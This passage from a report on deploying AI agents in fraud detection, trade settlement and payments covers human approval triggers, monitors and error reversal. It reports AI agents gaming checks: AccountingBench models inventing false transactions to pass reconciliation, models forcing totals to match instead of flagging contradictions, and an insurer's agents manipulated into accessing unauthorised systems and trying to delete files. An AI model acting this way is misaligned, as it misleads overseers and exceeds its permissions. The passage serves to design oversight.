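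Some of the gaps lay outside the scores. The system barely covered deposits of money orders and similar instruments, and did not distinguish money orders from the others. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, often in sequence and for round sums. Legal 500 describes about 220,000 suspicious groups of them, worth over $660 million in total. Each group typically came to just under $3,000, the amount at which identification rules apply. For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with subpoenas, police inquiries and other outside events. A bank can easily track that share, and a high figure suggests that its own monitoring is missing a lot.

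Problems also arose after detection. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing one auction company's accounts after more than 100 cases. The managers who looked after the company objected that it was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

Crowley and Priamursky describe two further faults. If an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, so one analyst's mistake could apply to every later match. The bank had also set certain risk factors to zero for some exempt customers, including the factors for structuring (splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting limit). Below-threshold sampling might find some of these customers, but comparing alert rates across groups would reveal the zeroed factors much sooner.

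The OCC (2024) had already faulted the bank's alert thresholds and investigation resources in December 2024. In October 2026 it added a $750 million penalty, which FinCEN credited against its own $1.2 billion penalty. With a separate sanctions settlement of $11.6 million, the total is $1.21 billion. According to KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees fighting financial crime and was "far along" with the remaining work.

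Customers will receive none of this money, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion fine over money laundering failures*, whereas the 2022 action compensated cardholders. The late reports covered more than $5 billion in transactions, but IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) notes that suspicious activity does not by itself prove a crime.

The bank admitted violations from January 2018 to July 2025, so during the pandemic it was missing suspicious activity in some accounts while its filters froze honest people's benefits. A single error rate for the whole bank would have combined these two problems. Before the penalties, a threshold based only on the bank's own costs would have seemed reasonable, because most of the harm fell on cardholders in one case and on the public in the other.

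### Applying these lessons to fraud agents

Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI, but they describe its monitoring as automated and based on fixed rules. The same outcomes would stay hidden from the bank if an AI agent made the decisions. Sampling would work the same way for an agent, because sampling needs only a list of decisions and someone competent to check them.

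An agent usually gives reasons for its decision, and these can be coherent even when the decision is wrong, as in Sharma's test. Reviewers should therefore see the evidence and reach their own decision before they see the agent's.

An agent that relies on similar past cases, as Sharma's did, can also repeat old clearances even if no one wrote a rule telling it to. If its own clearances go into the files it later consults, one mistaken clearance can lead to another. The bank can reduce this risk by marking which past decisions a person has verified and letting the agent rely only on those.

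Agents could do much of the work that Bank of America was reluctant to staff. Suppose an agent takes on 16,000 extra investigations a month and closes nearly all of them without a report. The bank then has to sample the closed cases for mistakes. If people recheck 300 and find none, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, which still allows for up to 160 missed reports a month. Rechecking 3,000 a month without finding a mistake would lower that to 16, but would take about 140 people if each rechecked one case per working day.

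Bank of America found the 8,900 missing reports by applying a new threshold to old alerts. Repeating an agent's old investigations is harder, because the original model may no longer be available and the customer's records may have changed. A bank can still have a newer agent or a person re-examine old cases if it has kept the evidence the first agent had. It should store this evidence for both cleared and blocked cases, along with the model and prompt versions, the steps taken and the decision.

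## Using agents to reconcile and settle trades

A post-trade agent's mistakes are easier to find than a fraud agent's. The two firms in a trade keep separate records of it, so a wrong price or quantity normally shows up as a discrepancy between the records, whereas a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. But an agent can also make a case look solved by removing the discrepancy without finding its cause.

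### One mismatched trade, step by step

Suppose a New York pension fund buys 1,000 shares on Monday and records a price of $50.10 a share, while its broker records $50.01. The trade is due to settle on Tuesday, and the fund has a post-trade agent to deal with the $90 difference.

The agent first reads both sets of records and decides which entries belong together. The likely error is a forced match, which pairs records of two different trades. If the fund bought another 1,000 of the same shares that afternoon at $50.01, the agent could pair the broker's faulty record of the morning purchase with the fund's record of the afternoon one, and every figure would agree. An ordinary program should therefore do the pairing, using the trade's reference number as well as the security and quantity, and the agent should not be able to widen the permitted price difference. Duco keeps its agent out of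 the matching for similar reasons. The program should also check that it has used every record exactly once.

Next the agent looks for the cause. Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, and this one might attribute the $90 to the broker's commission of nine cents a share. The firm can catch an invented explanation by requiring a document for each one and having a program redo the sum. If the broker's fee schedule lists two cents a share, the commission would be $20, not $90. Here the exchange's record shows $50.10, so the broker's figure is wrong.

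The documents an agent cites must be the ones that support its entry. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave language models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements and asked for accounting entries with references. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash got the account and the amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents from the bundle lowered it by 26.

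The agent then proposes that the broker change its record to $50.10 and that the fund's custodian (the bank that holds its securities) accept 1,000 shares against $50,100. The instruction to the custodian has to name the right accounts, but the agent may copy an outdated account number for the broker from an old e-mail. A program should fill in the account from a directory that the agent can't edit. When someone asks to change the directory, a member of staff should ring the broker on a phone number already on file, because fraudsters also send messages announcing new bank details.

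After an agent sends a settlement instruction, the connection may time out before the custodian replies. The agent can't tell whether the custodian received the instruction, and if the agent resends it, the custodian may get two.

Finally, a person or a system has to confirm that the trade settled. An agent may still be waiting for the broker's answer when the cut-off for Tuesday's settlement passes, or it may close the case because the custodian replied "received". A timer outside the agent should transfer the case to a person while there is still time to act. The case should stay open until the depository reports that the shares and the cash have moved.

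### Making a repeated instruction harmless

Timeouts are rare, but a large firm sends enough instructions for them to matter. If it sends 10,000 cash payments a day and 0.2% time out, the agent does not know whether 20 payments went through. If half of them did, and the agent simply retries all 20, it pays ten of them twice. At $50,100 each, the duplicates total $501,000 a day.

The standard remedy is a unique key, called an idempotency key. Software builds it from details of the obligation, such as the trade number, purpose and version number (for example, "T4471-cash-1"). The payment gateway stores the key before it forwards the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the gateway returns the result of the first and sends nothing, so the agent can retry any number of times without duplicating the payment.

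This protection disappears if the agent makes up a new key for each attempt, so the key has to come from the trade. The gateway should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount. If the firm needs to change the amount, it should create version 2 only after the bank confirms that it has cancelled version 1. Two genuine part-payments for one trade need separate keys. Since the gateway can crash after storing the key but before sending the payment, it has to check the payment's status with the bank before treating it as done. Ideally the bank recognises the same key.

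*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder version. It tested accounting agents in software modelled on that of the finance-technology company Ramp, and the software blocks any request identical to one the agent has already made. This stops an agent from repeating the same request endlessly, but it is a poor safeguard for payments. A retry with one changed word in the reference field gets through, and a genuine second payment identical to the first is blocked.

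Many securities settlement systems offer some protection against duplicate instructions, because a delivery needs a matching instruction from the other side. Without one, the duplicate stays unmatched and does not settle. Cash that a firm can send without a matching instruction, such as margin, lacks this protection.

### Totals that must balance

In the second check, the opening balance, plus what came in, minus what went out, must equal the closing balance. This applies to cash and to each security separately.

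On Tuesday morning the pension fund has $5 million in cash and 20,000 shares of the stock it is buying. Its purchases due that day cost a total of $2 million, including $50,100 for this trade. By the evening it should have $3 million and 21,000 shares. The custodian's statement can differ from this in several ways.

| Cash at the custodian | Shares at the custodian | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
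| $3,000,000 | 21,000 | The trade settled correctly |
| $2,949,900 | 21,000 | The fund paid twice |
| $3,050,100 | 20,000 | The trade did not settle |
| $3,000,090 | 21,000 | The trade settled at $50.01 |

The cash and share totals are much more informative together than either is alone. If cash is short by exactly the value of one trade but the number of shares is correct, that strongly suggests a duplicate payment.

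This check misses errors that cancel out. If the agent pays one broker $500 too much and another $500 too little, the total is correct even though both payments are wrong. The firm should compare totals for each account and counterparty as well as for the whole day.

Totals can also agree because the same item is missing from both sides. In one task that Benchek and colleagues describe, an agent had to check costs that a law firm had advanced on behalf of clients. The detailed ledger and the general accounts both showed zero, and several supporting balances also agreed. The agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, concluded that no amounts needed to change. It had missed $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees that the firm had booked as its own expense instead of as an advance. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that governed how to treat them.

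### AccountingBench, 2025

A balance check is also of little use if the agent can write the entries that the check adds up. Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, encountered this problem in AccountingBench, a test in which language models closed a real company's books month after month. The company sold software subscriptions and had millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose gave the models a year of its financial data and compared their balances with a certified accountant's.

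Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the best models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later the balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before correctly interpreting the source data. They struggled to correct these errors, eventually stopped trying, and built the next month's accounts on top of them.

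Small monthly errors can build up to such a result. A model that adds a new 1% error every month, always in the same direction, is nearly 13% off after a year if nobody corrects the errors.

The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose, quoted in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News that frontpage reproduces, explained that they could do so by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", although Penrose had explicitly told them not to. One participant in the discussion had proposed that an AI system can keep trying until it passes a check, if the check is automatic and easy to run. AccountingBench is a good argument against doing this when the system can pass the check by making things up.

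Other participants pointed out that human bookkeepers also invent entries, which accountants call plugs, to close a gap. But a firm can usually ask the bookkeeper about a plug, and an agent can produce them much faster.

The obvious precaution with a post-trade agent is to let it propose entries but post only those that match a record from outside the firm. The firm should also start each day from the custodian's balances, not the agent's closing figures from the night before. A mistake made on Monday then shows up as a discrepancy on Tuesday morning instead of carrying over into Tuesday's accounts.

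AccountingBench covered one company, and its percentages are out of date because it tested models from 2025. Penrose does not appear to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

### What newer models can do

Benchek and colleagues come closest to a re-test, although their tasks are separate and errors don't carry over from month to month. Their 160 tasks are set at month-end in ten fictional companies, and 61 involve reconciling two sources. The agent has to find and read an average of 7.5 files per task. Experts wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each answer, and a language model applied them. Its judgments matched those of human graders 97% of the time.

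Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% in reconciliation. Fully solving a task was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, had the highest pass^8, at 2.6%, which means it solved about four tasks in all eight attempts. There were 93 tasks that no model fully solved in any attempt.

These scores are probably lower than an agent would achieve on an average day's work. The researchers picked tasks that were difficult for three earlier models and left out any that required the agent to ask a person a question. Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI, built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent.

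In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, most of the main failures came from faulty reasoning about documents the agent had already found, and none came from using the software wrongly. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a report from a charity's programme director as the donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. A post-trade agent could make a similar error by taking a broker's remark that a price "looks fine" as an agreement to change it.

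Models score higher on simpler tasks. Woosung Chun, finance chief of the accounting-software company DualEntry, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got 79.2% right across 101 accounting workflows, while the much older GPT-4 got 39.8%. This is a vendor's own test, but the results are consistent with the general impression that models have improved a lot and still fail too often to post entries unchecked.

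Giving an agent the results of a balance check can help it correct its errors, but has one serious side effect. In an experiment by Tumpati and colleagues, models wrote accounting entries and reported the resulting balance sheet, but the two often disagreed. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the one it reported was correct in only 7%. The researchers had a program add up the entries and tell the model which totals disagreed and by how much, without revealing the right answer. The model could then make one revision. For the three models tested this way, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

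Some bundles contained contradictory documents, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, Gemini 3 Flash identified the contradiction 13 percentage points less often, Qwen 3 235B 17 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 52 points. With only 23 such bundles, these drops amount to three, four and twelve cases, and the first could be chance. Still, a message that two totals differ by $2,800 evidently pushes a model to make them agree. Arithmetic can't show which record is right when a broker's confirmation conflicts with the exchange's record. A firm should search for contradictions first and record the result where the agent can't overwrite it.

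### Deciding which payments to send first

A trade can settle late even when both firms' records agree, because the buyer's bank may not have the cash at the right moment. Large payments between banks usually go through systems that settle each one individually in central bank money. A bank has to set aside cash or collateral for this, which costs money, and it can reduce that cost by waiting for incoming payments and reusing them. If it waits too long, its own payments are late, and other banks that were counting on them have to wait too.

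In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could make such choices. They used OpenAI's o3 in ChatGPT, with no special training, describing situations to it and asking what it would do. They ran each of the three main scenarios ten times, each in a fresh session.

In the first, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. Changing "urgent" to "priority", or the amounts from dollars to billions of dollars, made no difference.

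Lowering the probability of the urgent payment also made no difference until it was tiny. At 0.5% the model still held back the small payments every time, and at 0.1% it did so in seven runs out of ten. The prompt gave no costs, so we can't say this was wrong. But at 0.5%, holding back makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment would cost more than 200 times as much as delaying the small ones. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in these answers, but the answers could just as well reflect a habit of caution that depends little on the numbers.

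In the second scenario the bank again has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There is a 90% chance that $2 will come in during the first period and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 and held the $2, a consistent choice but one the paper calls not fully optimal. If the $2 comes in, the bank could have sent the $2 payment and still had exactly $10. If it doesn't, the bank is short of $10 even after sending only $1. Sending $1 therefore carries the same risk of missing the urgent payment as sending $2. The model also planned to release the $2 payment once the money arrived, which would leave the bank with $9, too little to cover the urgent payment.

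In the third scenario, the model must decide how much cash to set aside at the start, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment is waiting, and delaying it costs 1%. The bank has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in the first period and another $5 in the second. In the second period, there is also a 90% chance that it must make an urgent $10 payment. The bank must borrow at a higher rate to cover any shortage at the end. The model chose $5 after 55 seconds. It gave the same answer in eight of ten runs and set aside more in the other two.

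Five dollars looks like a good choice, but the model miscalculated the chance of having to borrow as 0.00045, or 0.045%. After the first payment the bank has nothing left, so it needs both incoming payments to cover the urgent one. If all three payments are independent, the chance that the urgent payment arises and at least one incoming payment doesn't arrive is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, roughly 40 times the model's figure. An error of that size could change the decision if the stakes were larger or the loan more expensive.

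Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, fill in an online form with similar multiple-choice questions. Some questions described suspicious requests, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form by itself and tended to refer the suspicious cases to a person. Aldasoro and Desai don't report a score for these answers.

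The model was never connected to a payment system, and no other bank reacted to what it did. The second limit matters because a bank's best choice depends on what the others do. If every bank used the same cautious model and held back its payments, each would be waiting for money from the rest. The working paper concludes that routine cash management could be automated. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, Aldasoro and Desai ask more modestly whether such models can "assist" with it, which fits the evidence better.

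### Less time, and a price for each late day

Before May 2024, American institutional investors had until 11:30 a.m. on the day after a trade to affirm its details for automatic settlement. Under T+1, the deadline is 9 p.m. New York time on the day of the trade, which is 2 a.m. for a fund manager in London. The time for finding and fixing a mismatch after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. has fallen from 19½ hours to five. A trade that misses the deadline can still settle on time, but it needs more manual work.

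Six clerks who need 15 minutes for each exception can clear 120 in five hours. If an agent collects the documents and drafts the correction, and a clerk needs only five minutes to check it, the same team can clear 360. This is the most convincing use of a post-trade agent, since it saves time without letting the agent send anything by itself. It works only if five minutes is enough for a clerk to notice an explanation the agent has invented.

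In October 2027, the European Union will shorten the standard time for settling securities trades from two business days after the trade (T+2) to one (T+1). At present, two firms that resolve a mismatch on Tuesday evening can still settle Monday's trade on time, because it is due on Wednesday. Under T+1 the trade will be due on Tuesday, so the same correction will come too late.

Late settlement in the EU also carries a cash penalty. Since February 2022, depositories have charged the responsible party for each business day of delay and passed the money to the other side. Under the rates introduced then, a failed delivery of liquid shares costs one basis point (a hundredth of 1%) of their value per day, and the rate for government bonds is a tenth of that. The penalty is €5 a day on €50,000 of liquid shares and €1,000 a day on €10 million. If the two instructions match only after the due date,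 depositories count the penalty from that date and charge whichever side was late.

These amounts can mislead an agent whose only goal is to avoid penalties. It would accept a wrong price that costs its firm €90 to avoid a €5 penalty. The firm should give the agent the full cost of each choice, including what the firm would lose by accepting the price and how likely it is to recover the money later.

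Running the agent also costs money. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 used $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25, but their scores were less than four points apart. Those tasks are much larger than resolving one price mismatch, but a firm with thousands of small exceptions should still compare the cost per case with the penalty it hopes to avoid, and leave the simple cases to ordinary rules.

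### Whether agents can reduce settlement fails

The argument for using agents to reconcile and settle trades starts with mismatched and late instructions. Resolving these is largely a matter of reading, comparing and chasing, and an agent can work on hundreds of them at once, at any hour. A study by researchers at Stanford and MIT, summarised by Public Accountant, offers some support from ordinary bookkeeping. It found that accountants using AI software closed the month 7.5 days sooner with no loss of quality, although they were still doing the accounts themselves with the software's help.

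However, many trades fail because the seller doesn't have the securities, and reconciling records that are already correct won't fix that. An agent might notice the shortage earlier and suggest borrowing the securities, but someone has to be willing to lend them at a price the seller will pay. An agent at one firm also can't make the other firm answer its messages.

How much an agent can reduce settlement fails depends on what causes them. Suppose a firm has 100 fails a month, of which 40 come from wrong or late instructions, 50 from missing securities and ten from missing cash. An agent that prevents half of the instruction fails reduces the total by 20%, and one that prevents all of them still leaves 60. The benefit could be larger if fails come in chains. A seller may be unable to deliver only because someone else failed to deliver to it, so repairing one trade then allows several to settle.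 The benefit could also be smaller, because an agent that sends wrong corrections creates new fails.

A firm could test whether an agent helps by randomly assigning half of its exceptions to its usual team and half to a team with the agent, then comparing how many trades in each group settle on time. It would also need to count the corrections it later reversed, because forcing matches could make the agent's results look better than they are. No firm appears to have published such a comparison.

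No firm, court or regulator appears to have publicly reported a loss caused by a post-trade agent. This is only weak evidence that the agents are safe, because few are known to be in live use, and when a mismatch costs money, the two firms normally settle the claim between themselves without announcing it.

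## Deciding when a person must approve

A clerk who checks an agent's corrections protects the bank only if she notices the wrong ones. If the bank requires approval for every action, it must either pay a very large staff or have its staff approve actions very quickly. The bank therefore has to choose which actions a person must approve in advance, and then measure how many errors the approvers catch.

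### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board published the final version of its sound practices for AI in finance. One of the 12 practices is human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary. In its June draft, the Board wrote that firms adopting the practices must still meet their obligations under local law.

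The final version calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A trigger is a condition set in advance, such as a refund above £200 or a payee the firm has never paid before. The June draft suggested approval by one or two people for transactions "above a certain value" and left each firm to choose the value.

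The amount of money involved can't be the only trigger for human approval. In the final report, DIGIT describes a large life insurance company that found, during tests, that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A trigger based on value would not have applied to either action, because neither was a payment.

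The agent shouldn't decide when a trigger applies, since Sharma's fraud agent never passed a case to a person. The June draft mentions a low confidence score as one possible reason to bring in a person, but in the Princeton tests the agents' confidence predicted their errors poorly.

The June draft had also advised firms to adapt their human-resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees", but the Board removed this advice from the final version. Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

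A firm should give each agent an identity and a supervisor, and cancel its access when it is taken out of service, as it does for employees. But managers also give employees more freedom as they gain experience. Someone who has handled £500 refunds carefully for a year will probably be careful with £5,000, and she'll ask if an instruction seems absurd. A year of good refunds is much weaker evidence about an agent whose model or prompt changed last week. The firm should therefore review an agent's approval triggers after every such change, and not relax them just because the agent has been in service long.

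People disagree about how much voluntary guidance will achieve. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the June draft to influence how supervisors judge banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the Board that firms under commercial pressure to move fast would be choosing from a "menu". It feared a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". JPMorganChase told the Board that it was strongly aligned with the Board's approach, which is consistent with either view. The final version's demand for triggers gives supervisors something definite to ask for, but a bank could meet that demand with a very high trigger, such as £10 million.

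### Before the action, by exception, or afterwards

In the June draft, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision. The draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person steps in periodically or only when necessary. A third option is to let the agent act and have people review a sample of its actions later.

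Suppose a fraud agent investigates 10,000 alerts a day and recommends a decision on each. If a reviewer needs four minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 667 hours a day, which requires about 95 people working seven productive hours each. Fraud continues at weekends, so a bank whose reviewers work five days out of seven needs about 133 of them, before allowing for holidays and illness.

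A bank with only 60 reviewers on duty can let alerts build up or shorten each check. If reviewers spend four minutes on each alert, they finish 6,300 of the day's 10,000 and leave 3,700 for the next day, so the backlog reaches 18,500 after five days. If they have to finish all 10,000, they get about two and a half minutes for each. The manager's reports will show the backlog but may not show the shorter checks, so shortening the checks can look like higher productivity.

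Requiring approval only for exceptions takes far fewer reviewers. Suppose the agent gets 100 of the 10,000 decisions wrong, and the bank's triggers pick out 500 alerts that include 60 of those errors. These alerts are harder than average, so reviewers spend 12 minutes on each, which requires about 14 people. If they catch 80% of the errors in the alerts they review, they stop 48 a day. The other 52 get through, including 40 that no one reviewed.

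If the 95 people who check everything also notice 80% of the errors, they stop 80 a day. The bank would employ 81 more people to stop 32 more errors. If each person costs £250 a day, the extra staff are worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about £630. But people who see one error in every hundred cases may well become less attentive than people who see one in every eight or nine. If the larger team notices only half the errors, it stops 50, two more than the team of 14.

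Reviewing decisions afterwards takes even less staff time. Three people can check a random sample of 300 decisions a day at four minutes each. They can use the sample to estimate the error rate, but they can correct the mistakes they find only if the bank can still undo them. Later review is therefore suitable for short holds if done the same day, but not for payments over an instant system.

A bank would normally combine these methods. The table gives one possible arrangement for a cautious bank.

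| What the agent wants to do | What people do |
|---|---|
| Hold a payment for up to an hour | Review a sample the same day |
| Release a small payment to a payee the customer has often paid | Review a sample the same day |
| Release a payment to a new payee | Approve it first |
| Freeze an account | Confirm it within an hour, or the freeze ends |
| Change the bank details of a broker or supplier | Two people approve, and one of them rings a number already on file |

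The rule for freezes lets the agent act before a thief can empty the account, but requires a person to approve any freeze longer than an hour. It also specifies what happens if nobody answers. Without such a rule, the outcome depends on the software's default, as when payments in the Pix simulation went through once their hold ran out. An action that is hard to undo should not go ahead without an answer. If nobody approves extending a freeze, it ends and the customer regains access to her money, so the bank also needs enough staff at night to confirm genuine fraud within the hour.

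### Do approvers catch errors?

The June draft calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It warns of automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's recommendations. It advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, a habit it calls rubber-stamping.

A bank can learn little from published research, including the fraud studies that Gabani reviewed, about how common this is among people who supervise fraud agents. But it has reasons to expect trouble. A reviewer with four minutes may not have time to check an explanation that is coherent but wrong, like those in Sharma's test. Staff may also ignore warnings, as Knight Capital's did with 97 e-mails.

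Approval rates are hard to interpret. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each alert sees 105 a day. If the agent is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a 35% chance (0.99¹⁰⁵) of finding nothing to refuse on a given day. A five-day week (525 alerts) without a refusal would be very suspicious, since a perfect reviewer has only a 0.5% chance of one. But if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of such a week rises to 59%. As the agent improves, the approval records of careful and careless reviewers become more alike.

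The bank can learn more about how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. It takes cases whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation with a plausible explanation to each, and mixes them into the normal queue. Software has to stop any approval of a planted case from taking effect. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because a misspelt name is easier to spot than a missing document. They should also be rare. If one case in ten is planted, reviewers will probably be more alert than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

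The bank can run a small experiment to measure how much the agent's advice misleads reviewers. It gives the same past cases to two randomly chosen groups. One group sees the agent's recommendation from the start, and the other decides first and sees it afterwards. Suppose that, on cases where the recommendation is wrong, 60% of the first group's decisions are right, compared with 85% of the second group's initial decisions. Seeing the advice first has then lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on those cases. It may also have raised accuracy on cases where the agent was right, so the bank should compare the gains and losses before deciding when to show the advice.

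Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to. If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%. But the second person often sees that a colleague has already approved. Suppose the second approver goes along with the first in half of the cases where the first missed an error, and checks properly in the other half. The pair then misses 12% of errors, three times as many. Two people who read the same incomplete screen can also miss the same error, however careful they are. A second approver helps the bank more if she uses different information, for example by phoning the broker.

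Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. DIGIT lists "workforce deskilling" among the risks in the Board's final report. If an agent handles every routine case for two years, new staff may never learn what an ordinary case looks like, which makes unusual ones harder to recognise. Having people decide some cases without the agent would keep them in practice and show whether the bank could still cope if it had to switch the agent off.

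### Using software to watch the agents

A person can't follow an agent that takes dozens of steps a minute. The Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the Board warned in June that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at scale shaped the draft's advice on oversight. Under the draft, monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

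Some of this monitoring doesn't need a language model. The June draft recommends watching for an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires. An ordinary program can check this in every case, at very little cost, by comparing the accounts the agent opened with the accounts in the case. A language model is more useful for questions that involve reading, such as whether an invoice supports the agent's explanation.

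Suppose a software monitor checks all 10,000 of the fraud agent's daily decisions and flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones, along with 5% of the correct ones. People have 575 decisions to review, about 14% of them wrong. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take about 16 people. If they notice 80% of the flagged errors, they stop 64 a day, compared with 48 for the team of 14 that relied on triggers. The monitor is useful even though most of its flags are false.

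These numbers depend on the monitor catching errors that the agent doesn't recognise. A monitor built on the same model may make the same mistake, and an attacker could mislead both with an instruction hidden in an invoice. The bank can reduce this risk by using a different model for the monitor and by first giving it the proposed action and the bank's own records, adding outside documents only where it needs them. Some risk may remain, so the bank should plant errors to test the monitor as well as the reviewers.

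If the monitor flags 20% of correct decisions instead of 5%, people have about 2,060 cases to review and the bank needs about 59 reviewers. Someone will then want to make the monitor less sensitive, much as Bank of America's managers concentrated on reducing the number of cases. The bank should estimate how many more errors would get through before anyone changes the setting.

The safest arrangement is to let the monitor hold an action but never approve one that would otherwise need a person. If the monitor is wrong, the result is usually a delay. A monitor that can also approve actions removes the human check in the cases where the bank decided it needed one. Holds can still do harm if the monitor stops thousands of payments at once, so the bank needs to limit the number of holds and have someone on duty who can release them.

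### What the approver needs to see

An approver should see the exact action she is approving, including the amount, payee, account and time. Software should take these details from the pending instruction, because the agent's summary could differ from it. She can check "Tell the custodian to accept 1,000 shares against $50,100", but "Resolve the price mismatch on trade T4471" is too vague. If any detail changes after she approves, the software should ask her again.

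She also needs to see the evidence in a useful order. For the pension fund's trade, the screen could show the fund's record, the broker's record and the exchange's record side by side, with links to the originals. Anything that contradicts the proposed action should be near the top, above any minor warnings. The agent's recommendation can come last, after she has recorded her own view. This takes longer, so a bank may want to reserve it for actions that are expensive or impossible to reverse.

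The approval screen should show what the firm can't undo. For an instant payment, it might show that the bank can't recall the money after release and will depend on the payee's bank to return whatever is left. It should also show the consequences of waiting, such as missing a 4 p.m. settlement deadline, since an approver who sees only the danger of acting may refuse too often.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a ten-minute form, five refusals use up the time for about 12 other alerts, and a reviewer with a daily target will soon learn to avoid refusing. The form should be short, and the target should allow time for refusals. She also needs to be able to hold the action while she asks for more information. The June draft suggests measuring the quality of reviewers' decisions and recommends that the people who monitor an agent should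 not be the ones who designed it.

The approver's refusal must also have some effect. Bank of America's compliance staff advised closing an auction company's accounts, but their advice had no effect. A bank can let a senior manager overrule an approver, but it should require the manager to give reasons in writing and record the decision under his or her name.

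## Reversing a wrong payment, trade or account freeze

Approvers will still miss some of an agent's errors, and the bank then has to undo them. This gets harder as the payment or trade proceeds. While the money is in the bank, one employee can cancel the instruction. After that, the bank needs the recipient's agreement, a rule that overrides the recipient, or a court order.

### From cancelling to suing

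Suppose the fraud agent releases the £900 transfer and the builder turns out not to exist. If the payment is still in the bank's queue, someone can remove it at no cost. Once it has left the queue, the time available to cancel depends on the system. A custodian can usually withdraw a settlement instruction until the other side has matched it, but a Faster Payments transfer becomes final within seconds.

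Once the transfer is final, the customer's bank can only ask for the money back. The payee's bank normally can't take money from its own customer just because another bank reports a mistake. A real builder who received the same deposit twice will probably return one of them, but a fraudster will try to empty the account before anyone asks. If a fraudster takes out half the remaining money every 20 minutes, £450 of a £900 payment is left after 20 minutes and about £110 after an hour. The bank should therefore ask as soon as it sees a likely error and work out the cause later. But the request may lead the other bank to freeze an honest payee's money, so a person should confirm the request first if that takes only a minute or two.

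A payment can be reversed without the payee's consent if a rule allows it, as with a card chargeback. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, but they use their own money and do not reverse the original transfer.

If no rule helps, the bank can sue. This is slow, but a judge can order the recipients not to move the money before the trial.

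The table compares the usual ways to undo a completed transaction without suing.

| Transaction | How to undo it | Who can start | Deadline | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Chargeback | The cardholder, through the issuing bank | Often 120 days from the purchase or expected delivery | Proof that the cardholder agreed to the sale and got the goods |
| Faster Payments transfer | Request to return the money | The sender, through her bank | None for asking, but the money may leave within minutes | The payee refuses or has spent it |
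| Share trade on a US exchange | The exchange cancels it as clearly erroneous | Either broker, or the exchange itself | Normally 30 minutes after the trade | The price was too close to the market price |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient sends it back | Nobody can compel it through the system; the sender can ask | None | The recipient ignores the request or sells the tokens |

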